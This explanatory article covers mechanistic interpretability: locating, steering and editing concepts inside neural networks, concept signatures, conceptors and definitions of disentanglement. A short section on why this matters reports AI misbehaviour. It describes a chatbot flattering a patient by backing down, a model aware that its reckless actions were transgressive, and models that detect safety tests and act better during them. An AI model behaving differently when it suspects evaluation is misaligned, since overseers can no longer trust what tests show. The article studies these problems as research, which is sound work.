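# Whether geometric representations of concepts learned by a neural network can be isolated and edited as units

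## What it means to change one concept inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer writes down what a verb tense is. Yet a network that predicts text well has to use information about tense, and researchers can often find traces of it in the numbers the network computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these internal numbers and how they produce the network's behaviour. One of its open questions is whether a learned concept is a separable part of the network, which a researcher could find and change without changing anything else.

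A concept here is a property that a set of inputs share, such as past tense, being a dog, or being a Tuesday. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also allow for concepts that no human language has a word for, provided the same information recurs across different contexts. The sentence "The critics loved the film" has a tense (past) and a sentiment (positive), two of the concepts for which Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) label sentences in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. A writer can change only the tense ("The critics love the film") or only the sentiment ("The critics hated the film"). The question is whether editing the network's internal numbers can also change one concept without changing the others.

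### How a sentence becomes a list of numbers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). The network looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, then passes the lists through a series of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which is why researchers describe concepts geometrically.

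A transformer layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer $\ell$ has two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

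The attention step (Attn) moves information between tokens. If the text so far is "The critics loved the film, and so", the next word should probably be "did" rather than "do". The network can only predict this correctly if information about the tense of "loved" has reached the position of "so". The feed-forward step (MLP) works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to it (the original transformer used one that turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

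Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A trace of tense from layer 10 is therefore available to layers 11, 30 and 60, and each may use it for a different purpose. The individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 407th number to represent tense. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a single neuron could in principle correspond to a single concept.

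Space in the stream is also scarce. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A network could store more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition.

### Finding a concept and changing it

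A direction might represent tense even if no single number does. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers in the list, such as up a little in the first and down a lot in the second. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode high-level concepts, such as tense and sentiment, as directions or low-dimensional flat subspaces (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). If $\phi$ is the direction for past tense, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly an activation vector $h$ represents the past tense. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers all concepts, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. "Feature" is the usual word for a candidate unit of this kind, most often a direction.

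A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a concept's direction. The researcher collects sentences with known tenses, records their activation vectors at some layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for present-tense ones. If this works on new sentences, tense is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use it there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy cannot show which direction, if any, the network relies on.

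Probes need labels, and hence a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller-purpose network whose only job is to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, almost all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give an approximation $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

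$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Dictionaries can be enormous: *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions one of about 34 million features for the middle of a single model. The features come without names. Someone, or some other model, has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for.

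Steering is the step from reading to changing. The researcher alters activation vectors while the network runs and watches what happens to the output. A common recipe takes the average activation vector for present-tense sentences, subtracts the average for past-tense ones, and adds the resulting vector $v$ to the stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher with an SAE can instead encode the vector, set the coefficient of one feature to a chosen value, and decode again. Mueller and colleagues then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that its own errors do not pass for effects of the steering. It is also possible to erase a concept by removing the part of $h$ that lies along the probe's direction:

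$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

After this operation, the probe can no longer distinguish past from present, but some information about tense may remain in directions the probe did not detect.

### Three conditions for a unit

None of these operations guarantees that the researcher has changed a concept, the whole concept and only that concept. A concept is manipulable as a unit when it meets three conditions:

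- Location: a researcher can find where and how the network represents it.
- Reach: changing that representation changes the concept wherever the network uses it.
- Selectivity: other concepts stay as they were.

For the sentence about the critics, reach means that the next word changes from "did" to "do" and that later outputs, such as a French translation or an answer to whether the critics have already seen the film, also reflect the new tense. An edit that changes the next verb but leaves the translation in the past tense has changed only one use of the concept. Selectivity means that the critics still love the film, that there is still more than one of them, and that the text is still in English.

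Other papers use similar criteria under different names. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions by completeness and selectivity. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, ask whether a subspace contains all the information about a concept and whether it contains any about other concepts. Their tests use classifiers on activation vectors, so they concern what can be read from the network, while reach and selectivity, as defined here, also concern what the network then does.

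All three conditions come in degrees, and reach and selectivity tend to conflict. A gentle edit may miss some of the places where the network represents tense. A stronger edit is more likely to catch them all, but as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes, it may also do more "collateral damage" to other representations, making it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the target concept or from the damage. Researchers can also only check selectivity against a list of other concepts, and that list is never complete. Some concepts also cannot be changed independently. An edit that turns a dog into a chair should also make it stop being an animal, so that change should not count as a side effect.

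### The argument in three premises

The case for treating learned concepts as units that people can store, combine and edit rests on three premises:

1. Concepts have clean geometric descriptions.
2. Trained networks store concepts in that form, or in one from which it can be recovered.
3. Changing the stored form changes that concept alone.

Premise 1 is about concepts and their examples, and it could be true even if no network used it. One theory makes it precise with a concept signature, a matrix that records the polynomial equations that all examples of a concept satisfy. Premise 2 is about what training produces, and together with a method for finding the stored form, it is enough to establish location. Reach and selectivity depend on premise 3, which is about all the later layers that take the stored concept as input.

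Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims. Even if tense and sentiment sit in separate places, changing tense can still affect sentiment, as a toy version of the running example shows. Mueller and colleagues ask whether features in general can be changed independently when they are stored separately.

Suppose that at some layer the activation vector for "The critics loved the film" has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The number $a$ is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and $b$ is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative. The two concepts lie at right angles and a probe for either one is always right, so they are stored about as cleanly as possible. Suppose also that later layers set the tense of the next verb from $a$, the star rating, if someone asks for one, from $b$, and the warmth of the following sentences from $b + 0.5a$, perhaps because the past-tense reviews in the training text happened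 to be warmer than the present-tense ones.

| | Stored tense $a$ | Stored sentiment $b$ | Verb tense ($a$) | Star rating ($b$) | Warmth ($b + 0.5a$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tense reversed | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tense reversed, sentiment raised to compensate | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Reversing the tense leaves the stored sentiment unchanged, and a sentiment probe at this layer would detect no change. But the text the network writes loses two thirds of its warmth. For a lukewarm sentence with $b = 0.3$, warmth would fall from 0.8 to −0.2, turning a mildly favourable review unfavourable. In this example, premise 2 holds fully and premise 3 is false. The effect of changing both numbers is just the sum of the two separate effects, so the concepts do not interact in any complicated way. Mueller and colleagues point out more generally that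 features can have purely additive effects and still each affect several concepts.

Searching for a direction that has the right effects, rather than using the one in which the network stores tense, helps only to the extent that later uses of the concept require the same change. One search method is distributed alignment search, which, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains, fits the direction directly to the outcomes of interventions. In the toy network, such a search could find the edit in the last row of the table, which reverses the tense and keeps the warmth at 1.5 but doubles the star rating. Holding the warmth steady requires $b$ to rise by 1, while holding the rating steady requires $b$ to stay the same, so no single change to the two numbers does both. In a real network, one has to measure whether the later uses require the same change.

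Premise 3 can also fail through duplication. The vector could have a third number $c$ that always equals $a$ on ordinary sentences but that no later layer uses. A probe that relies on $c$ would be as accurate as one that relies on $a$, but steering along it would do nothing. *Pretty Linear Liars* is about this situation, where a variable can be decoded but the network does not use the probe's direction. If instead some later layers read tense from $a$ and others from $c$, changing only one number changes the concept only for the layers that read it. The edit has missed the other copy, but it can look as if it was just too weak.

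Some definitions don't fully separate the premises. Barez and colleagues, for instance, count a geometric structure as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour associated with it, so their definition already includes part of premise 3. This section keeps the premises separate because the evidence for them comes from different kinds of experiment. Probes and reconstruction errors provide evidence about what a network stores, but only interventions can show what happens when someone changes it. A successful intervention doesn't establish the earlier premises, because a direction that reliably switches a behaviour on and off may be one of several structures involved and need not match any simple description of the concept.

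### Why the answer matters

Much of the practical interest in editing single concepts comes from the hope of correcting AI systems without retraining them. One example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is a medical chatbot that rightly sends a patient to hospital, then backs down when the patient objects. A steering vector against this kind of flattery is easy to make. If the network represents giving in to pressure as a separate unit, the vector fixes the problem. If the same direction also contributes to admitting real mistakes, the vector could make the chatbot stubborn, and a test for flattery alone would not reveal this.

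Developers already use such methods to assess their own models. In June 2026 Anthropic drew on analyses of internal representations to conclude that its model Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. A finding like that requires little more than locating a concept in the network, while an intervention also has to change it. For example, language models can sometimes tell that they are in a safety test and behave better because of it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* proposes suppressing this awareness with a steering vector so that the test shows how the models ordinarily behave.

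When Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, according to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it does not suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in deployment as well as in the laboratory, in which case the edit removed some of that ability and the result overstates the danger. Anthropic would need to respond differently in each case, and deciding which explanation is right requires knowing what else the edit changed.

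## Concept signatures: describing a concept by the equations its examples satisfy

Li, Meka and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Mechanisms for Representing, Indexing and Manipulating Concepts*, give a precise mathematical form to the argument's first premise, that concepts have clean geometric descriptions. They treat a concept as a collection of objects with shared properties, where a property is a polynomial equation that every object in the collection satisfies. For example, the points of a circle around the origin share the equation $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = r^2$. The set of points that satisfy a list of such equations is called an algebraic manifold, and it usually has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Learning a concept then means recovering its equations from examples. The signature method does this using only an average and some standard linear algebra, whereas deep networks usually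 learn concepts by training a classifier.

### From examples to a matrix

The method begins with a feature map $\phi$, which lists every product of an example's coordinates up to a chosen degree. These products, or monomials, have nothing to do with the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. Any polynomial of that degree is a weighted sum of monomials, so a vector of weights $p$ describes it completely, and its value at $x$ is $p^\top \phi(x)$. From $N$ examples, Li and colleagues compute the moment matrix

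$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

which holds the average of every product of two monomials. Multiplying it by $p$ on both sides gives

$$p^\top M p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(p^\top \phi(x_i)\right)^2$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so a polynomial lies in the null space of $M$ (the set of vectors that $M$ maps to zero) exactly when it equals zero at every example. Finding the equations that all the examples satisfy therefore means computing the null space of one matrix.

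The heart of the signature is the projector $T$ onto that null space. If $u_1, \dots, u_q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, then $T = \sum_j u_j u_j^\top$. To test a new point $x$, one forms $S(x) = \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$, multiplies it entry by entry with $T$, and adds up the results:

$$S(x).T = \phi(x)^\top T \phi(x) = \sum_{j} \left(u_j^\top \phi(x)\right)^2$$

The score is the total squared error over all the equations, so it is zero only for points that satisfy them all. The full signature also includes $M$ and a looser projector $T_\epsilon$, which allows polynomials that are nearly zero on the examples.

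In the toy network from the previous section, with its two numbers $a$ (tense) and $b$ (sentiment), past-tense sentences have $a = 1$ whatever their sentiment. With $\phi = [1, a, b]$, the only equation they share is $a - 1 = 0$, and the score is $(a-1)^2/2$, so past-tense sentences score 0 and present-tense ones score 2. If all the examples were also positive, they would share the equation $b - 1 = 0$ too, and the signature would describe "past and positive" instead of "past".

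Li and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring non-degenerate examples. In effect, any equation of the chosen degree that all the examples satisfy must hold on the whole manifold. They prove that, with enough such examples and a feature map of high enough degree, the points with score zero are exactly the points of the manifold.

### The unit circle, worked through

For a circle, the feature map has to go up to degree 2. It then lists six monomials: the constant 1, the two coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, the square $x_1^2$, the mixed product $x_1x_2$ and finally the square $x_2^2$. With the monomials in that order, the equation $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1 = 0$ has the coefficient vector $w = [-1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1]$. It is the only equation of this degree that all points of the unit circle satisfy, apart from multiples of itself. The squared length of $w$ is 3, so $T = ww^\top/3$ and the score is

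$$S(x).T = \frac{(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)^2}{3}$$

The point (1, 0) scores 0 and (2, 0) scores $9/3 = 3$. The centre of the circle scores only 1/3, although it is as far from the circle as (2, 0). So the score shows whether a point is on the circle, but it is a poor measure of how far away the point is.

Li and colleagues write the signature as $I - ww^\top$ in their lemma about the circle, but this does not match their definition. With that matrix, the point (1, 0) would score 3 even though it is on the circle. The definition and the membership test agree, so the error is in the lemma, and the lemma's conclusion still holds once the matrix is corrected.

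With too few examples, the signature may not describe the whole circle. The four examples (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) satisfy the circle's equation, but they also satisfy $x_1x_2 = 0$ because each lies on an axis. The null space then has two dimensions, and the signature describes only those four points, where the circle meets the axes. Adding (0.6, 0.8) removes the second equation, since $0.6 \times 0.8$ is not zero.

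| Point tested | Score after four examples | Score after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the circle | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), on the circle | 0.23 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (2, 0), outside | 3 | 3 |

*Data analysis from empirical moments and the Christoffel function* (Pauwels, Putinar and Lasserre, 2018) studies the same matrix as a statistical tool and proves that the equations are exactly right, with probability one, as soon as the number of random examples reaches the rank that $M$ would have for the whole manifold. For a circle at degree 2, that number is again 5. This guarantee is unusual, because most statistical estimates only improve gradually with more data.

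Examples are guaranteed to give a concept's correct signature only if they are spread smoothly over the manifold and the manifold is not a union of smaller algebraic sets. Pauwels and colleagues show how this fails for two crossing lines, one horizontal and one vertical, when each example is equally likely to fall on either. With probability $1/2^n$, all $n$ examples land on the horizontal line and the signature misses the vertical one. With ten examples the risk is about one in a thousand, and adding more never removes it entirely. A concept that covers several separate kinds of thing would have the same problem.

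### Combining two concepts

Once two concepts have signatures, Li and colleagues can compute the signature of their overlap without going back to the examples. They use the complementary projector $F = I - T$ and claim that

$$F(U_1 \cap U_2) = \left(F(U_1)\,F(U_2)\right)^{n} \quad \text{for very large } n$$

Projecting a vector onto one subspace and then the other, again and again, leaves anything in both subspaces untouched and gradually shrinks everything else.

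A floor and a wall at right angles need only one round. The floor is the set of points with height zero, so projecting (1, 1, 1) onto it gives (1, 1, 0). Projecting that onto the wall gives (1, 0, 0), which lies on the line where the two planes meet. When the planes are nearly parallel, each projection removes very little. Badea, Grivaux and Müller cite the exact formula for the largest remaining error after $n$ rounds in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010). It is $c^{2n-1}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the subspaces. Cutting the unwanted part to 1% takes about 150 rounds for planes 10 degrees apart and about 15,000 for planes 1 degree apart.

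Computing the null space of $T_1 + T_2$ easily avoids the slowness, because it gives the same intersection in a single calculation. Small angles also cause a second problem that is harder to avoid. For planes 10 degrees apart, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $T_1 + T_2$ is about 0.015, so anyone who has to treat values below 0.02 as noise would conclude that the two planes are the same.

The formula is only partly right for curved concepts. Take the unit circle and a second circle of the same size centred at (1, 0), which cross at two points. Repeated projection combines the two circles' equations into a test that accepts only those two points. The combined signature contains two independent equations, but a signature computed directly from the two points contains four, because the polynomials of degree at most 2 that vanish at both points form a four-dimensional subspace of a six-dimensional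 space. The same concept therefore has different matrices depending on how its signature was computed. This would affect a system that recognises stored concepts by comparing matrices, though not a membership test.

Intersecting two concepts also differs from finding what they have in common. The intersection of the dog and cat manifolds should be empty, because nothing is both a dog and a cat. The equations that both dogs and cats satisfy, however, might describe something like mammals. Averaging the two moment matrices and taking the null space of the result gives these shared equations, because a polynomial vanishes on the combined examples only if it vanishes on both sets.

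Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tried a linear relative of this algebra on three small language models. A conceptor is a matrix computed from the activation vectors $x_i$ for a concept:

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

$R$ is the moment matrix for $\phi(x) = x$. $C$ multiplies a direction by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how large the examples' components along it are, whereas $F$ either keeps the direction or discards it. As $\alpha$ grows, $C$ approaches $F$. Conceptors have their own versions of AND, OR and NOT.

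AND was useful only for related concepts. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular subspaces and 1 means identical ones, sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, which left too little shared structure for a meaningful AND. Two related political topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights, overlapped by about 0.50, and their AND was informative. Low overlap does not mean that the concepts exclude each other, since a sentence can be both positive and conservative. Degeneracy probably explains part of the low overlap. If the sentences used for sentiment contain little politics, political directions will be nearly absent from the sentiment conceptor, just as an all-positive sample of past-tense sentences builds positivity into the signature for "past".

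### Signatures of signatures

A signature is a list of numbers, so it can serve as an example in its own right. Li and colleagues use this to build general concepts from particular ones, and concentric circles are their clearest case. A circle of radius $r$ has the coefficient vector $w_r = [-r^2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1]$ and the signature $T_r = w_rw_r^\top/(r^4+2)$. Apart from signs and repetitions, only three different nonzero quantities appear in this matrix:

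| Radius | $A = r^4/(r^4+2)$ | $B = -r^2/(r^4+2)$ | $C = 1/(r^4+2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 8/9 | −2/9 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 81/83 | −9/83 | 1/83 |

Every row satisfies $A + 2C = 1$ and $B^2 = AC$. These equations, along with the zeros elsewhere in the matrix, describe the concept of a circle centred at the origin. A circle of radius 4 fits this description even though it was not one of the examples. A circle centred elsewhere does not fit, because its equation has a linear term in $x_1$ or $x_2$, which makes entries nonzero that should be zero.

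Li and colleagues say that a few different radii are enough. Three radii are enough for the linear equation, but not for the quadratic one. Within the plane $A + 2C = 1$, the signatures lie on an ellipse, and an ellipse is a conic, which takes five points to determine. So the second-level signature requires at least five circles of different radii.

The same construction covers other families. Rotating an image changes its moments smoothly, so the signatures of all the rotated copies lie on a curve, and the signature of that curve does not depend on the image's orientation. Li and colleagues suggest that a stick figure could consist of about six curves, and that its signature would be the signature of those curves' signatures.

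Describing motion combines this idea with intersection. If one object starts at (0, 0) and another at (0, 3), and both move right at the same speed, their positions at time $t$ are $(t, 0)$ and $(t, 3)$. Appending a 1 gives $(t, 0, 1)$ and $(t, 3, 1)$, and each path spans a plane through the origin. The two planes meet in the line through (1, 0, 0), which is the shared direction of motion without the starting positions. The plane for any other object moving right also contains this line, wherever the object starts, but the plane for an object moving up does not contain it.

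### A dictionary at every layer

Li and colleagues also propose a learning system built from these operations. Each layer keeps a memory of recent signatures, except the first, which stores the latest inputs. When a new input arrives, the system finds the $K$ stored items closest to it in angle and computes the signature of that group. This signature represents the input at the next layer, which stores it and compares it with earlier signatures. Repeating the process would produce circles from points and the idea of a circle from circles. The system could also look up an input in a long-term dictionary of concepts it has already found.

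The grouping step relies on the fact that if enough points lie on a $k$-dimensional manifold, some of them must lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. The number of points required grows exponentially with $k$, so the step works best for very simple concepts, where $k$ is small. Grouping by nearness can also fail where two manifolds cross, because a point's closest neighbours there come from both, and a signature computed from a mixed group would describe neither concept.

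One can look up a stored concept by multiplying two signatures entry by entry and adding the results. For concepts with a single equation each, this gives the squared cosine of the angle between their coefficient vectors. The unit circle scores 0.67 against a circle of radius 2 and 0.49 against one of radius 3. Li and colleagues give the similarity of concentric spheres as 1, but it only approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

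The proposed link to transformers is that attention could do the grouping and feed-forward layers the computing of signatures. The evidence is a theorem about a two-layer network with random weights. A hidden unit with random weight vector $r$ takes the product $r^\top x_i$ for every example, squares it and averages the results, which gives $r^\top M r$ (with $\phi(x) = x$). Each unit thus provides one random measurement of $M$. Multiplying each measurement by $rr^\top$ and averaging over very many units gives

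$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r^\top M r)\, rr^\top\right] = 2M + \text{tr}(M)\, I$$

where $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$. Subtracting a multiple of the identity and halving the rest recovers $M$. (Li and colleagues have different constants in their proof, but the conclusion holds.) A second layer gives $M^2$ in a similar way, and high powers of $M$ reveal its null space.

The theorem shows that a wide network could compute signatures with hardly any training. Real transformers, however, have trained weights, rarely use squaring as their nonlinearity, and have no separate dictionary of concepts at each layer. The theorem does not show whether training leads them to compute anything like $M$.

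### Concepts that equations describe badly

Suppose the hours of the day are points on a circle, and "morning" is an arc of it. Any polynomial that is zero along an arc of a circle, however short, is zero on the whole circle, so "morning" has the same signature as "hour of the day". Pauwels and colleagues state the general rule that the null space of $M$ describes the smallest algebraic set containing the data. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets a learner who has seen one part of a manifold recover all of it, but it is an advantage only if the concept extends to the whole manifold.

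"Tall" is worse because it is an inequality. If it means at least 185 cm, the heights of all tall people fill an interval, and only the zero polynomial is zero throughout an interval. The null space is then empty, $T$ is zero, and every height passes the test. With a finite sample, the outcome depends on the degree. For three tall people of 186, 190 and 201 cm, a degree-2 signature contains no equations, so it wrongly accepts someone of 150 cm. A degree-3 signature contains $(x-186)(x-190)(x-201) = 0$, so it wrongly rejects someone of 188 cm.

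One reply is to apply the theory to activation vectors instead of raw inputs. A neuron that computes $\max(0, 185 - x)$ outputs exactly zero for everyone who is at least 185 cm tall, so in activation space the examples of "tall" satisfy a linear equation. A signature can then describe "tall", but the network must already have learned the right threshold, which is the hard part. The same problem affects concepts whose examples are matrices, such as "circle". A matrix with $B$ positive also satisfies the equations for "circle" above, even though it corresponds to $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ being negative, which is impossible for real points.

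Repeatedly intersecting concepts cannot separate two atomic concepts that always occur together. Li and colleagues argue that if every concept is a combination of a few atoms, repeated intersection will find the atoms. For example, if one concept combines atoms $a$ and $b$ and another combines $b$ and $c$, their intersection is $b$. But if $a$ and $b$ appear only together, every intersection contains both or neither, so the procedure returns the pair as a single atom, and more data with the same pattern will not split it.

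Too many atoms can also produce false atoms. In three dimensions, let concept 1 be the plane that contains the directions $a$ and $b$, and concept 2 the plane that contains $c$ and $d$. The concepts share no atom, but any two different planes through the origin meet in a line, and the procedure would return that line as an atom. This is the situation in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. Treating a concept as the separate lines $a$ and $b$ instead of the plane through them would avoid the false atom, but the degree of the equations would then rise with the number of atoms.

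### The size of the matrix

A language model's activation vectors are much longer than those in the examples so far. A vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million monomials up to degree 2, so $M$ would have some 70 trillion entries. Up to degree 3, there are more than 11 billion monomials.

Li and colleagues reply that the signature's size need not depend on the length of the vectors, because one can compute the signature after applying a random linear map into a much smaller space. Such a map approximately preserves the distances between points on a smooth low-dimensional manifold, and the distances from the manifold to a test point chosen in advance. Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 50 reduces the number of degree-2 monomials to 1,326.

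Degree 2 may not be enough. If polynomials of degree $r$ in $k$ free variables generate the manifold, its equations can have a degree as high as $r^k$. The bound on the signature's size is roughly $r^{k^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants in the exponent. This is manageable for a curve or a simple surface. With five free variables and $r = 2$, however, the degree could reach 32, and even a 50-dimensional space has more than $10^{22}$ monomials up to that degree. Many five-dimensional manifolds will have simpler equations than this worst case, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

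Long vectors also make it hard to tell real equations from accidental ones. With 1,000 past-tense sentences and 4,096 numbers per vector, at least 3,097 linear equations hold for every example because there are fewer examples than numbers. If the concept lies in a 20-dimensional subspace, nearly all of those equations are real, and a small sample was enough to find them. If it does not, the equations will fail on new past-tense sentences. Only examples left out of the calculation can distinguish these cases. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, tests essentially this ability. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a low-dimensional subspace or manifold at a given layer, and it tests whether a shape recovered from some instances of a concept, such as animals, also contains the rest.

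### Evidence from trained networks

Nearly all the theory's guarantees assume that the examples of a concept lie on a low-dimensional algebraic or smooth manifold, and they establish what one can then compute. The 2023 version contains no experiments. In the abstract of the January 2026 revision, Li and colleagues limit the definition to "a simple primitive concept" and add that a method with a dictionary of concepts can learn several types of hierarchical structure in data. The abstract does not mention tests on networks trained in the ordinary way.

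The nearest such test is in *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* (Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025). They cut off ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, at an intermediate layer after training them on small photographs. They then compressed the layer's activation vectors to 128 numbers and looked for polynomials of degree up to 5 that were nearly zero on all the images of one class. A linear classifier used the sizes of these polynomials' values on each image to predict its class. With 100 classes and about half the layers removed, accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the complete network. The same number of randomly chosen monomials gave lower accuracy, so the calculated polynomials did carry information about the classes.

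Several details weaken this as support for clean signatures. Most of the polynomials described the dataset as a whole and were close to zero for other classes too, so Pelleriti and colleagues had to discard the least distinctive ones. They then adjusted the remaining coefficients by gradient descent to tell classes apart, so the polynomials no longer described only what each class had in common. Exact equations were of no use because, with a high enough degree, they describe only the sample itself, as with the three tall people. But allowing some error is also a problem, because the full set of approximate equations implies every polynomial. Pelleriti and colleagues expect the method to work less well where classes overlap or have many dimensions, and they suggest transformers for future work.

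They used the equations only to classify images. Editing would also require choosing a point, because a signature specifies a whole set of acceptable ones. Suppose a network stores sentiment as $h_2$ and tense as $h_1 + 0.5h_2$, which is 1 for past and −1 for present. A positive past-tense sentence might be at (0.5, 1). The nearest point that satisfies the present-tense equation is (−1.1, 0.2), but moving there removes most of the positive sentiment. The point (−1.5, 1) also satisfies the equation and leaves the sentiment unchanged. The signature for "present" gives both points a score of zero, so choosing the second requires knowing how the network represents sentiment too.

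## What counts as a disentangled representation

Changing a sentence's tense without touching its sentiment is easy if the network keeps the two concepts apart. Researchers call a representation disentangled when it does this for all the concepts of interest, but they mean different things by "apart". Much of the literature is about images, and it uses the word "factors" for the properties that vary from one image to the next, such as an object's position or colour. Four senses of "disentangled" are common:

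- Coordinate-wise: each factor has one number in the vector to itself.
- Subspace: each factor has a subspace to itself, which can have several dimensions and lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.
- Symmetry-based: each kind of change in the world, such as moving or recolouring an object, changes one subspace and leaves the others as they were.
- Interventional: changing the stored form of one factor changes how the network behaves with respect to that factor and no other.

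The interventional sense amounts to selectivity. The other senses are about storage, and a representation can satisfy some of them while failing others:

| Representation | Coordinate-wise | Subspace | Symmetry-based | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense $a$ and sentiment $b$ as two numbers, with later layers using $b + 0.5a$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The sum $a + b$ and the difference $a - b$ | no | yes | yes | depends on later layers |
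| Hue as a point on a circle | no | yes | yes | depends on later layers |
| An object's orientation as three angles, one per axis | yes | yes | no | depends on later layers |

In the sum-and-difference case, each number depends on both concepts, but tense still has its own direction, (1, 1), and so does sentiment, (1, −1). Coordinate-wise disentanglement means little for the residual stream, because its individual numbers have no special status. It is a more reasonable requirement for neurons or SAE features. Mueller and colleagues found that steering an SAE feature often changed several concepts even when the feature mostly tracked one, much as in the toy network in the top row.

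### Defining factors by what changes

Deciding whether factors are separate requires a list of them, and it is often unclear what belongs on it. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) starts instead from transformations that change some properties of the world and leave the rest alone. These transformations must form a group, which roughly means that one can combine any two of them and undo any one.

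Suppose the group splits into independent parts, $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, and $f$ is the map from states of the world to vectors. The representation is disentangled with respect to that split if

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w) \quad \text{for every transformation } g \text{ and state } w,$$

and if the vector space divides into subspaces $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$. The equation means that changing the world and then computing the vector gives the same result as computing the vector and then making the corresponding change to it.

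Higgins and colleagues use the example of a grid on which an object moves horizontally or vertically and changes colour, with each property wrapping around at the end. If the grid has four columns, a network could place them at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Moving one column to the right is then always a quarter turn, even from the last column back to the first. Horizontal position takes up two numbers, so the representation fails the coordinate-wise test but passes the symmetry-based one. The network they trained on such images learned roughly one number per property. It captured ordinary moves well but did not preserve the cycle, because the step from the last column to the first differed from the others.

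Some factors that look separate cannot be disentangled under this definition, whatever the network does. Rotations about the x-, y- and z-axes are an example, because their order matters. If a ball has a mark on top, at (0, 0, 1), a quarter turn about the x-axis followed by one about the y-axis moves the mark to (0, −1, 0). In the opposite order, the same turns move it to (1, 0, 0). The group of rotations therefore does not split into one part per axis, and orientation has to remain a single factor.

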